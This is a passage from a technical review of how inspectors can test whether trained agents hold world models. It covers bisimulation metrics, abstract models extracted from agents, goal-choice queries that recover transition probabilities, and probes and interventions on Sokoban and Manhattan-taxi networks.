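| 5×5 grid with an agent that turns and moves forward | 85.6% | 13.3% |
| 5×5 grid whose opposite edges connect | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| VizDoom, a 3D game seen in first person | 81.0% | 59.3% |

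In VizDoom, where the researchers set each turn to 36 degrees, the heading returned to its starting value after ten turns and the latent position did not change. The model learned the size of the turn from images, but the designers supplied the circle and specified which actions affect which coordinates, so a circle in this latent space is not evidence that the model discovered rotation by itself.

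Neither form of regularisation uses rewards, so both can separate states that bisimulation merges. For the robot in the 3×3 grid, a latent space with a circle for the heading and a plane for the position would separate all four versions of a situation that differ only by quarter turns. This latent space would match the bisimulation metric poorly, but it would map the environment more completely.

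### A metric from the model's own predictions

Explicit models also allow a comparison that doesn't depend on how the latent space is arranged. We propose computing a bisimulation metric from the rewards and transitions that the model predicts, then comparing it with the metric of the real environment. Sun and colleagues, and Shimizu and Tomizuka, already use predicted next states in their training targets, but they do so to adjust the encoder.

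Suppose the model is deterministic, predicting a reward $\hat{r}(z,a)$ and a single next latent state $g(z,a)$. Its own metric is then the solution of

$$\hat{d}(z,z') = \max_a \Big[\,|\hat{r}(z,a) - \hat{r}(z',a)| + \gamma\,\hat{d}\big(g(z,a),\, g(z',a)\big)\Big]$$

Applying this equation repeatedly shows that $\hat{d}(z,z')$ is the largest discounted sum of reward differences that any single action sequence can produce from the two states. The inspector can estimate it by rolling the model forward from both states with the same actions. If the environment is also deterministic and a simulator can start from any state, the same procedure gives the true distance $d$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, stopping after 44 steps lowers the result by less than 0.1. Trying every sequence of 44 actions is infeasible, and a random sample gives only a lower bound on each distance.

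If every reward that the model predicts along these sequences is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, each reward difference is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, and hence

$$|\hat{d} - d| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With errors of up to 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the two distances differ by at most 0.2.

The inspector would then have three distances for each pair of states: the latent distance, the model's metric and the environment's metric. Suppose the grid robot's encoder assigns arbitrary codes and its model is a perfect lookup table. The latent distances match the environment's metric poorly, but the model's metric matches it exactly. If an encoder merges $p$ and $q$, the model's metric gives a distance of zero between them, while the true distance is 2. If latent distances match the model's metric but not the environment's, the encoder has arranged the states according to a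 mistaken model.

For MuZero, taking the maximum over all action sequences would include those for which the model is least reliable, and a single exaggerated prediction could inflate the distance between two states. It would make sense to start with the agent's own policy and then try increasingly different ones. He et al. already compare predicted and real rewards for such policies, but only as discounted sums. The proposed comparison would count the reward difference between two states at every step.

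Comparing bisimulation distances can also miss errors. A model that predicted every reward 0.5 too high would have the right distances, and so would one that predicted the negative of every reward. The inspector should therefore also compare the predicted rewards with the true ones. A model that predicts a distribution over next states, like Dreamer's, would require the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distributions. JEPA-Bisim does not predict rewards, so the inspector would have to add another output, such as a probe for the ball's position, and the result would then depend partly on what the probe had learned.

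## Extracting an abstract model from a trained agent

Comparing distances gives an inspector a number or a plot. A small model would be easier to read and check: a list of abstract states, with the rewards and the transition probabilities between them. Building one from a trained agent takes four steps:

1. Run the agent and record its latent state, action and reward at every step.
2. Divide the latent states into groups, for example with a clustering algorithm, which puts nearby vectors together.
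3. For every group $C$ and action $a$, average the rewards and count where the action led. If the agent took $a$ in $C$ on $N(C,a)$ occasions, and $N(C,a,C')$ of these led to group $C'$, the estimated probability is $\hat{P}(C'|C,a) = N(C,a,C')/N(C,a)$.
4. Test whether the states in each group really share the same rewards and the same next-group probabilities, as a bisimulation requires.

The third step produces a table whatever the groups contain, so the value of the model depends on the fourth.

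### A grouping that fails the test

Suppose a building has two doors that look alike. A push opens the first with probability 0.9 and the second, which is stiff, with probability 0.1. If the door stays shut, the robot stays in front of it. The encoder maps the robot's situation at each door to almost the same vector, so the clustering algorithm puts both situations in one group. With 100 recorded pushes at each door, the table gives a probability of 0.5 that a push opens the door.

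That number is wrong for both doors. It also gives wrong predictions for a robot that is equally likely to start at either door. If the robot's first push fails, it is at the stiff door with probability 0.9, so a second push works with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The table still gives 0.5, because the group is a single state and the failed push doesn't change the prediction. The number also depends on who collected the data. If 180 of the 200 pushes had been at the easy door, the table would give 0.82 for the same building.

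To detect the problem, the inspector can split the group's records by some other fact, such as the exact position of the latent vector within the group or what happened just before. If the split separates the doors, the records will show one opening in about 90 of 100 pushes and the other in about 10 of 100. If the doors were identical, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points. A split that mixes the doors evenly shows no difference, so passing a few such tests is weak evidence that the states in the group behave alike. With a simulator that can start from any state, the inspector can also repeat the same action many times from two states in the group and compare the results.

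The fix is to split the group and test again. Other groups may then fail the test, because a corridor that leads to the easy door now differs from one that leads to the stiff door. The same splitting process is used to find the coarsest bisimulation.

Some groupings of states pass the bisimulation test too easily. If all states are in one group, every action leads back to that group with probability 1, so only a difference in rewards can show that the grouping is wrong. If every state has its own group, no group has two states to compare. The inspector also needs data on actions that the agent avoids. If an agent always pushes, its runs don't show what pulling would do, and a model built from them describes the environment only under the agent's own policy.

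### Early extracted models

In 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihen and Mannor applied this idea to deep Q-networks in *Graying the Black Box*. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer while the networks played three Atari games, plotted them with t-SNE, and clustered the points so that consecutive frames tended to stay together. They treated each move from one cluster to another as a single skill, even if it took many frames. They called the resulting model a semi-aggregated Markov decision process and used it to describe the agents' strategies.

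*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Greydanus and Fern, 2019) extracts finite-state machines from trained agents with memory. The method inserts small autoencoders into an agent's recurrent network, which force its memory and its processed observations into a limited number of discrete codes. The agent then behaves like a table that gives the action for each memory state and the next memory state for each pair of memory state and observation. A standard algorithm merges equivalent memory states. For one agent that played Pong perfectly, 3 memory states and 10 observations were enough.

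Such a machine is easy to read, but it models only the policy. It describes how the agent responds to observations and does not predict which observation will follow an action. Zahavy and colleagues, by contrast, also estimate the transitions between their clusters.

Later work sought models that a computer can verify. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) also used autoencoders to discretize the memory of recurrent policies, but their method needs a discrete environment and prior knowledge of its dynamics. Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018) learned discrete decision processes from continuous environments and planned with them, but their method did not guarantee accuracy. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) aimed to provide that guarantee for unknown, continuous environments.

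### Auto-encoded decision processes

Their motive is formal verification. A model checker is a program that can calculate, for example, the probability that a system ever reaches a failure state, but it needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues learn such a list by watching a trained agent act. Their model, a VAE-MDP, combines a Markov decision process with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into codes and reconstructs the data from them. Its main parts are:

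- an encoder $\phi$ that turns each environment state into a short binary code, which serves as the latent state
- a latent transition function $\bar{P}$ and a latent reward function $\bar{R}$
- a distilled policy $\bar{\pi}$, which imitates the original agent but sees only the code
- for continuous actions, a component that translates a few discrete actions into motor commands.

The code reserves some bits for labels such as "crashed", so no latent state can mix crashed and intact vehicles. The codes in the experiments had 9 to 16 bits, which allows 512 to 65,536 latent states.

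Training minimises the sum of a distortion and a rate. The distortion measures how badly the model reconstructs the next state, the action and the reward from the codes. The rate measures how far the code of the next state departs from the latent model's prediction. Because the distortion includes the error in reconstructing the state, the encoder can separate states that a reward-based bisimulation would merge.

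The rate term alone would favour collapse, as other self-prediction losses do. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues start training with a bonus for using many codes and no rate term, then gradually introduce the rate term and remove the bonus. They also replay transitions from rarely used latent states more often. In Cart Pole, an ordinary replay buffer left only two latent states in use.

### From prediction errors to bisimulation distance

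The guarantee depends on two average errors, called local losses, over the situations that the distilled policy visits in the long run:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,\bar{a}) - \bar{R}(\phi(s),\bar{a})\big|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}\; W\big(\phi P(\cdot|s,\bar{a}),\, \bar{P}(\cdot|\phi(s),\bar{a})\big)$$

Here $\phi P$ is the true distribution of the next code. Any two different codes are at distance 1, so the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance. The theorem bounds the average distance between a state in the environment and its code in the latent model, under the distilled policy:

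$$\mathbb{E}\; d^{\bar{\pi}}\big(s,\phi(s)\big) \le \frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The metric in this formula includes the factor $1-\gamma$ on rewards, and rewards lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so no distance exceeds 1.

The distance between a state and its code is at most the one-step reward error, plus the discounted one-step transition error, plus the discounted distance between the next state and its own code. Averaging this bound over the policy's long-run behaviour gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in the earlier calculation for rare rewards. Gelada and colleagues had only speculated that average errors imply such a link to bisimulation.

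A second result, for two states with the same code, multiplies the bound by $1/\xi(s_1) + 1/\xi(s_2)$, where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. Like Gelada and colleagues' bound on values, it is therefore weak for states the policy rarely visits. In a continuous environment, the chance of returning to exactly the same state is usually zero, so this result gives no finite limit for most pairs, a problem the average bound doesn't have.

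Only 33,424 steps are needed to estimate the average errors to a precision of 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, however large the environment is. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples, so consecutive steps from one run would not strictly qualify.

### How informative the measured bounds are

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on agents trained by deep Q-learning in Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, and by soft actor-critic in Pendulum and Lunar Lander. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The reward errors were low, but most transition errors ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

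These transition errors are too large for the general bound to be useful. With a discount of 0.9 and a transition error of 0.2, the bound on the average distance is 1.8, but no distance can exceed 1. For the bound to drop below 1, the error would have to be below about 0.11, or below about 0.01 with a discount of 0.99. The paper describes the measured values as upper bounds on the distance, but its formula multiplies the transition error by a factor that can reach 9 with a discount of 0.9. A sharper version of the formula gives a tighter bound when the latent rewards hardly differ, but it doesn't cover labels such as "crashed", which matter most for safety.

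Delgrange and colleagues point out that their estimate can exceed the true transition error. It averages 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next. If a fair coin flip determines the next code and the model correctly assigns each outcome a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5, although the true error is zero. In a deterministic environment, the estimate and the true error are the same, and most of these control tasks are deterministic apart from their random starting positions. Much of the measured error is therefore probably true transition error.

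The grouping itself is a likely cause. Suppose a cart moves 1 cm per step and each code covers 5 cm of track. The cart keeps its code from four out of five positions and leaves it from the fifth, so the best estimate is a 0.2 probability of leaving at each step. This gives a transition error of 0.32, within the range found in the experiments. The latent model also gives a 0.33 probability that the cart still has the same code after five steps, when it must have left. The positions within one code don't all have the same next-group probabilities, so the group fails the consistency test in the same way as the two doors.

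*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) revised the training method. The earlier method minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a substitute for the transition error, so successful training didn't guarantee a small bound. The new method compares the transitions that the original agent produces in the environment with those that the latent model produces under the distilled policy. It measures how much one set must change to match the other, adding up differences in states, actions and rewards, and includes the transition error directly as a penalty. Another penalty keeps the latent model's long-run behaviour close to that of the original agent.

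Delgrange and colleagues report that the new method distils policies up to 10 times faster and usually gives a more accurate latent model. It also needs no special replay buffer or separate training phases. They used the latent models to verify how long an agent can run before it fails, which a model checker can compute but average returns don't show.

### The original agent or its copy

The guarantees in both papers apply only to the distilled policy, not to the original network. A model checker can show that the distilled policy rarely crashes in the latent model, and a small enough bound would extend this result to the real environment.

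A distilled copy can earn the same return as the original policy and still behave differently. Even a close imitation can lead to different outcomes. If the copy chooses a different action on 1% of steps, independently, it will depart from the original at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. Delgrange and colleagues found that some copies did better than their originals, and suggest that distillation had removed some of the original's fragility. This is an advantage for someone who wants a reliable controller, but the copy may lack the flaws that an inspector is looking for.

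The method also doesn't use the original agent's activations. Its encoder takes the state of the environment as input and learns from the agent only through the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. To describe how the original agent represents its environment, one could train the encoder on its latent states instead. One could then measure how often the original and the copy choose the same action, especially in rare and dangerous situations, before applying conclusions about one to the other.

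### Reading transition probabilities from choices

An inspector can also query the agent without looking at its activations, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem assumes that the environment is fully observable and that the agent follows a deterministic policy and succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state is reachable from every other.

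Take a door that opens with an unknown probability $p$ when the robot pushes it, and suppose the robot also has two buttons, A and B. The inspector offers it a choice between two goals:

- press A first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times
- press B first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The first button press shows which goal the robot is pursuing, so the inspector can stop there. If $p = 0.3$, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal robot therefore presses B for $k = 0$, 1 and 2, and A from $k = 3$ onwards. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate $\hat{p} = 0.3$. A robot with $\delta = 0.4$ could switch as early as $k = 2$, since 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.2.

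With $N$ pushes instead of ten, the error is at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push adds two sub-goals, reaching the door and getting the specified outcome, and the button adds one. Such a goal therefore has $2N+1$ sub-goals, which turns this bound into the one given earlier.

The probabilities of rare events are hard to recover this way. If a push breaks the door with probability 0.001 or 0.01, the door will most likely survive ten pushes, so an optimal robot makes the same choices in both cases and the estimated probability is zero. To detect rare accidents, an inspector would need much longer goals and a robot competent at them.

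The theorem concerns the true probabilities, but the procedure can also reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs about them. If the robot believes that $p$ is 0.6, it presses B until $k = 6$ and the inspector reads off 0.6. At $k = 5$ it therefore chooses a goal with a 5% chance of success over one with a 95% chance, which a competent agent wouldn't do. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. An inspector who knows the true probabilities could compare them with the recovered model.

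### What the experiment recovered

In their test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues used a simplified version of the procedure, and each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals with up to 10 sub-goals | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
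|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

These agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model that the agent is known to have, not whether a model-free agent develops one.

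The extraction recovers the model well. Ten thousand steps give about 100 samples for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples produces an average error of about 0.03, which is about the same as the extracted model's error. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably in the agent itself, and asking it about longer goals can't remove that error. The theorem's worst-case bound is uninformative here because every agent failed some goals completely.

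### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. An agent may choose its first action at random, and the inspector looks for the point where A becomes more likely than B. This requires $\delta$ to be below ½. The chances of the two goals add up to 1, so an agent that chooses between A and B by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing.

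The error bound for random agents is weaker:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For $p = 0.5$, 25 pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, the allowed error is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for an agent without randomness. The inspector also has to ask the same question many times to find out which action is more likely.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of outcomes, but one can instead ask the robot to choose between one opening and a run of failures. With $p = 0.3$, three failures in a row are more likely than one opening (0.34 against 0.3), but four are less likely (0.24). This switch in preference places $p$ between 0.276 and 0.318. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ for goals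 with $n$ sub-goals, provided that $\delta$ is below ½. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment but expected weaker bounds from them.

The theorem also extends to hidden states, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, have no time limit, and allow random movement as an optimal strategy. A robot that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, whether it notices or not. Only its first decision requires knowledge, because it must judge which outcome is more likely.

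This explanation also weakens the original theorem as an account of why agents learn world models. To do well at these goals, an agent needs little skill at moving around and mostly has to know $p$ and do some arithmetic. An agent could be excellent at reaching places quickly and still fail at these goals. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result for hidden states false. If the goals referred to observations, an agent for which everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Which transitions one could recover from such an agent in general is an open question.

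Even where the theorem applies, the inspector has to define the states before querying the agent about them. The small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and no such list exists for an agent that sees camera images. Clustering activations has the opposite limitation, because it takes the groups from the agent but estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened in the environment. For an agent that accepts goals, an inspector could combine the two methods by finding groups in its activations and then offering it choices between goals defined by those groups. The groups would first have to pass the consistency test, because a group that contains both an easy door and a stiff one has no single transition probability for the agent to have learned.

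## Whether a matching abstraction shows that the agent has a world model

Suppose an inspector divides a trained agent's latent states into groups and finds that they match the groups of bisimilar states perfectly. The argument from this match to a world model has three premises:

1. The agent treats states alike if their latent states are close together.
2. The latent states form groups that match the groups of bisimilar states.
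3. Those groups are all one needs to know about the present to predict rewards and next groups.

Therefore, the argument goes, the agent has a world model.

Albers and colleagues never found a perfect match in an ordinarily trained agent, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that the agent has a world model. The agent may not use the groups, and it could know which group a state belongs to without knowing where each action leads from there.

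### Groups that the agent ignores

The activations that contribute most to the distances between latent states may have no effect on the network's later layers. Suppose the grid robot's latent state consists of two numbers. The first is 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, with one value for each group of bisimilar situations. The second is 1 if the robot should drive forward and 0 if it should rotate. The latent states form perfect groups, but if the last layer uses only the second number, those groups don't affect what the robot does. Conversely, if the last layer multiplies an activation by 1,000, two latent states only 0.01 apart can lead to very different actions.

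An inspector can intervene to test whether two situations are equivalent for the agent, by replacing the latent state from one with the latent state from the other and checking whether the behaviour changes. But if the network has no memory and the inspector replaces a whole layer through which all information passes, the test shows no more than comparing the agent's actions in the two situations would. The later layers receive exactly what they would have received in the other situation, so the agent acts as it would have there.

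A more informative test replaces only the part of the latent state that contains the groups. For the robot with two numbers, the inspector changes the first and leaves the second alone. Swaps between equivalent situations should leave the behaviour unchanged, but a robot that ignores the first number would pass that test too. The inspector therefore also needs to swap between situations that aren't equivalent. Changing 10 to 20 should make the robot act as the second group requires, and if it never does, the robot isn't using the groups.

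In an agent with memory, swapping the whole memory is informative because the agent then combines it with new observations. In the corridor, a lamp at the start shows which way to turn at the end. If the inspector swaps memories halfway along between a run with the lamp on the left and a run with the lamp on the right, both agents should turn the wrong way. If the lamps were on the same side and only the wall colour differed, the swap should change nothing.

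After such a swap, the inspector has to follow the agent for more than one step, because two situations may call for the same action now and different ones later. A partial swap can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, in which case the agent's reaction may reveal little about how it normally works. More fundamentally, Richens and colleagues argue that requiring an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its model of the world amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model in the first place. The inspector risks this circularity by assuming consistent behaviour, but the risk is smaller if the inspector measures that behaviour in a test the agent could have failed.

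### A policy that looks up its action

Now suppose the designers give the robot the number of its group, from 1 to 8. Its policy is a table with eight entries, each "forward" or "rotate". The latent groups match the bisimilar groups perfectly, and the robot uses them, because if an inspector changes the number, the robot does what the new group requires. But nothing in the table indicates which group comes next.

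The table is also too small to hold that information. It has eight entries with two options each, so it can hold at most 8 bits. Each of the 16 combinations of group and action leads to one of nine groups, counting the end state, so listing where they all lead could take about 51 bits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a general result. For a very broad class of rewards, an observer who starts with no knowledge of an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions (a uniform prior) gains exactly $n \log m$ bits about it by learning which deterministic policy is optimal. For eight states and two actions, that is 8 bits.

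An optimal policy carries some information about the dynamics, since it would not be optimal in every environment, but far too little to predict the next state. An agent that can pursue many goals effectively has a different table of actions for each goal, so its choices can reveal the transition probabilities. Even then, Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

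Richens and colleagues are also sceptical of the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues say it shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its environment has a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state would count as deterministic.

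Whether a large enough table could be a world model depends partly on the definition. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. But a table of next boards does qualify in the predictive sense of "world model", unlike the robot's table, which lists actions instead of their consequences.

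A real network doesn't receive the group number, so it has to learn the groups from observations. It arguably can't do this without learning the dynamics, but the finished network may have kept only the groups that training on the consequences of actions produced. Many different environments can also produce the same groups, so the groups alone don't identify the dynamics. For example, if three rooms give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, no bisimulation merges any of them, whichever doors connect them.

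Matching the distances as well as the groups is stronger evidence, because the distances depend on what follows from each state. But even if the distances match perfectly, an inspector can't learn from them alone which action has which effect. If "forward" and "rotate" exchanged their effects in every state, the predictions about what "forward" does would change, but the distances would stay the same because the bisimulation metric takes the largest difference over all actions.

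### Knowledge that the metric misses

A poor match does not show that the agent lacks a world model, either. An agent may represent mirror-image squares in a shared way, or know the whole floor plan of a museum that has no rewards. In both cases, its latent distances match the metric poorly because the agent knows more than the metric captures.

The agent could also store the dynamics in its weights, which, unlike its activations, stay the same from one state to the next once training ends. The rule "driving forward moves the robot one square in the direction it faces" is true on every square, so a network could implement it as one operation that it applies everywhere. Comparing the activations in two states wouldn't isolate that operation.

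False beliefs are harder still to find, because a metric computed from the true environment can show where the agent's latent states agree with the environment, but not what the agent wrongly expects. For example, the earlier states $x$ and $y$ are 1.8 apart, because $x$ always leads to the goal and $y$ sometimes leads to the dead end. If an agent gives both the same latent state, the inspector knows that this latent state misses a difference between them. But the agent might expect both to lead to the goal, both to the dead end, or both to the goal half the time, and each of these beliefs puts $x$ and $y$ at distance zero.

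An inspector has to look beyond a matching abstraction to find out what the agent expects. The inspector can read predictions from an explicit world model, or infer some expectations from the choices of an agent that accepts goals. An ordinary model-free agent has no explicit world model and doesn't accept goals, so the inspector has to look for predictions in its activations.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

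Bush and colleagues did this for an agent that plays Sokoban. In their version, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose layers keep a set of activations for every square of the board. It has three such layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick".

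The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations at that square. Such a probe can hardly compute a plan by itself, because it has only 160 parameters and no input from the other squares. The probes did far better than similar ones given the raw observation.

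When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grew at once. Some changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could go nowhere else, and within two more ticks the agent had redirected the other. In another level, it planned to push a box up through a corridor, although it couldn't get below the box to do so, and then switched to a longer route. The abandoned route shows a specific false expectation before the agent corrects it, which a metric computed from the true environment can't show.

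These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them. The researchers also measured plan quality across 1,000 games by making the agent wait for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks, as one would expect if the plan was improving. In the first 50 million steps of training, the probes' accuracy also rose with the number of additional levels the agent could solve when given extra ticks before moving. This is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

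The interventions provide the strongest evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target, by either a short or a long path. Without intervention, the agent took the short path. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short path, and the vector for the long path's direction to the activations at its start. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

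| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box along the long path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied a lot between repetitions, so the result for boxes in the first layer is the least certain. But an edit that merely disrupted the network would rarely make it solve the puzzle by a particular longer route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

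The agent also formed plans in levels unlike any in its training, for instance with five or six boxes, and revised them when a new wall blocked the way. It connected boxes to targets in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, though it sometimes lost these plans for unknown reasons. A table of memorised reactions to familiar levels couldn't easily explain this behaviour.

### How the network builds its plans

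Bush and colleagues showed that the agent represents and uses plans, but not how it computes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered another DRC agent with the same number of layers and ticks. They could read its plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square. In many channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a certain direction from there.

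They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier computation, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

Changing the path channels for boxes made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% with path channels and 20.7% with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without identifying the representation that causes it.

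The dynamics are in the weights that connect these channels. One set of weights extends a planned push to the right by one square. Similar weights exist for the other directions and for turns, and others work backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can take its place. If two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Four other separately trained networks had the same kinds of weights.

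Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model because the weights encode how each action changes a position. To test their understanding, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10×10 boards, could then solve a 40×40 level. Comparing latent distances would not have suggested this intervention.

The result also shows that a learned model can leave out part of the reward. Each step in Sokoban lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't seem to represent this penalty. The agent prefers shorter routes because they usually connect a box to a target before longer ones do, so it behaves roughly as if it were adding up the penalties.

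The findings from Sokoban may not generalise far. Sokoban's rules are the same on every square, and the DRC is designed to apply the same weights to every square, so the network didn't have to learn that the rules are the same everywhere. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one other game, Mini PacMan, and in one other type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

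### Different routes to the same place

Another test for a world model is whether a network treats different histories as equivalent when they lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and receive no rewards. The paper assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed rules about which moves are legal and where each one leads. Two states count as the same if exactly the same sequences of moves are legal from both. This is equivalent to bisimulation with legality in place of the reward.

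The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that end in different states and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are legal after only one of them. Both tests cover more than the next move because a model can make mostly legal moves without tracking the state. For example, on a board with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where a move is legal unless its column is full, a model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of states.

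Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns. The models differed in whether the rides followed shortest paths, slightly perturbed shortest paths or random walks:

| Training rides | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
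|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly but failed to treat equivalent histories alike in half the cases. When Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from its routes, the map contained impossible streets. When forced detours replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time, only 74% of its routes remained valid. The model trained on shortest paths was far more fragile. Replacing 1% of its turns with detours reduced its valid routes from 99% to 69%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had come close to recovering the true map.

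But the compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if the model accepts even one continuation after the first history and rejects it after the second. If the test tries 30 continuations and each has an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 55% of pairs pass. So a model could score 0.50 even if it represents the histories in each pair almost identically and makes only occasional mistakes later.

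### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found something close to this in the activations of the model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe given the current activations and a legal move could also predict the next intersection in 89.2% of cases, for intersections it hadn't seen in training. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined from the compression test, including 94 that failed it, the activations after both histories indicated the correct shared intersection.

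To show that the model uses this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's typical activation pattern and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that leads to the destination from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections. The edit is a partial swap between states that are not equivalent, and there is a clear prediction about how it should change the behaviour.

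The model makes illegal turns even though its map is good, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to the way it tracks its position. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger than it. When the researchers lengthened the continuations in the compression test by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the activations still indicated the correct shared intersection after both histories in 99.8% of cases.

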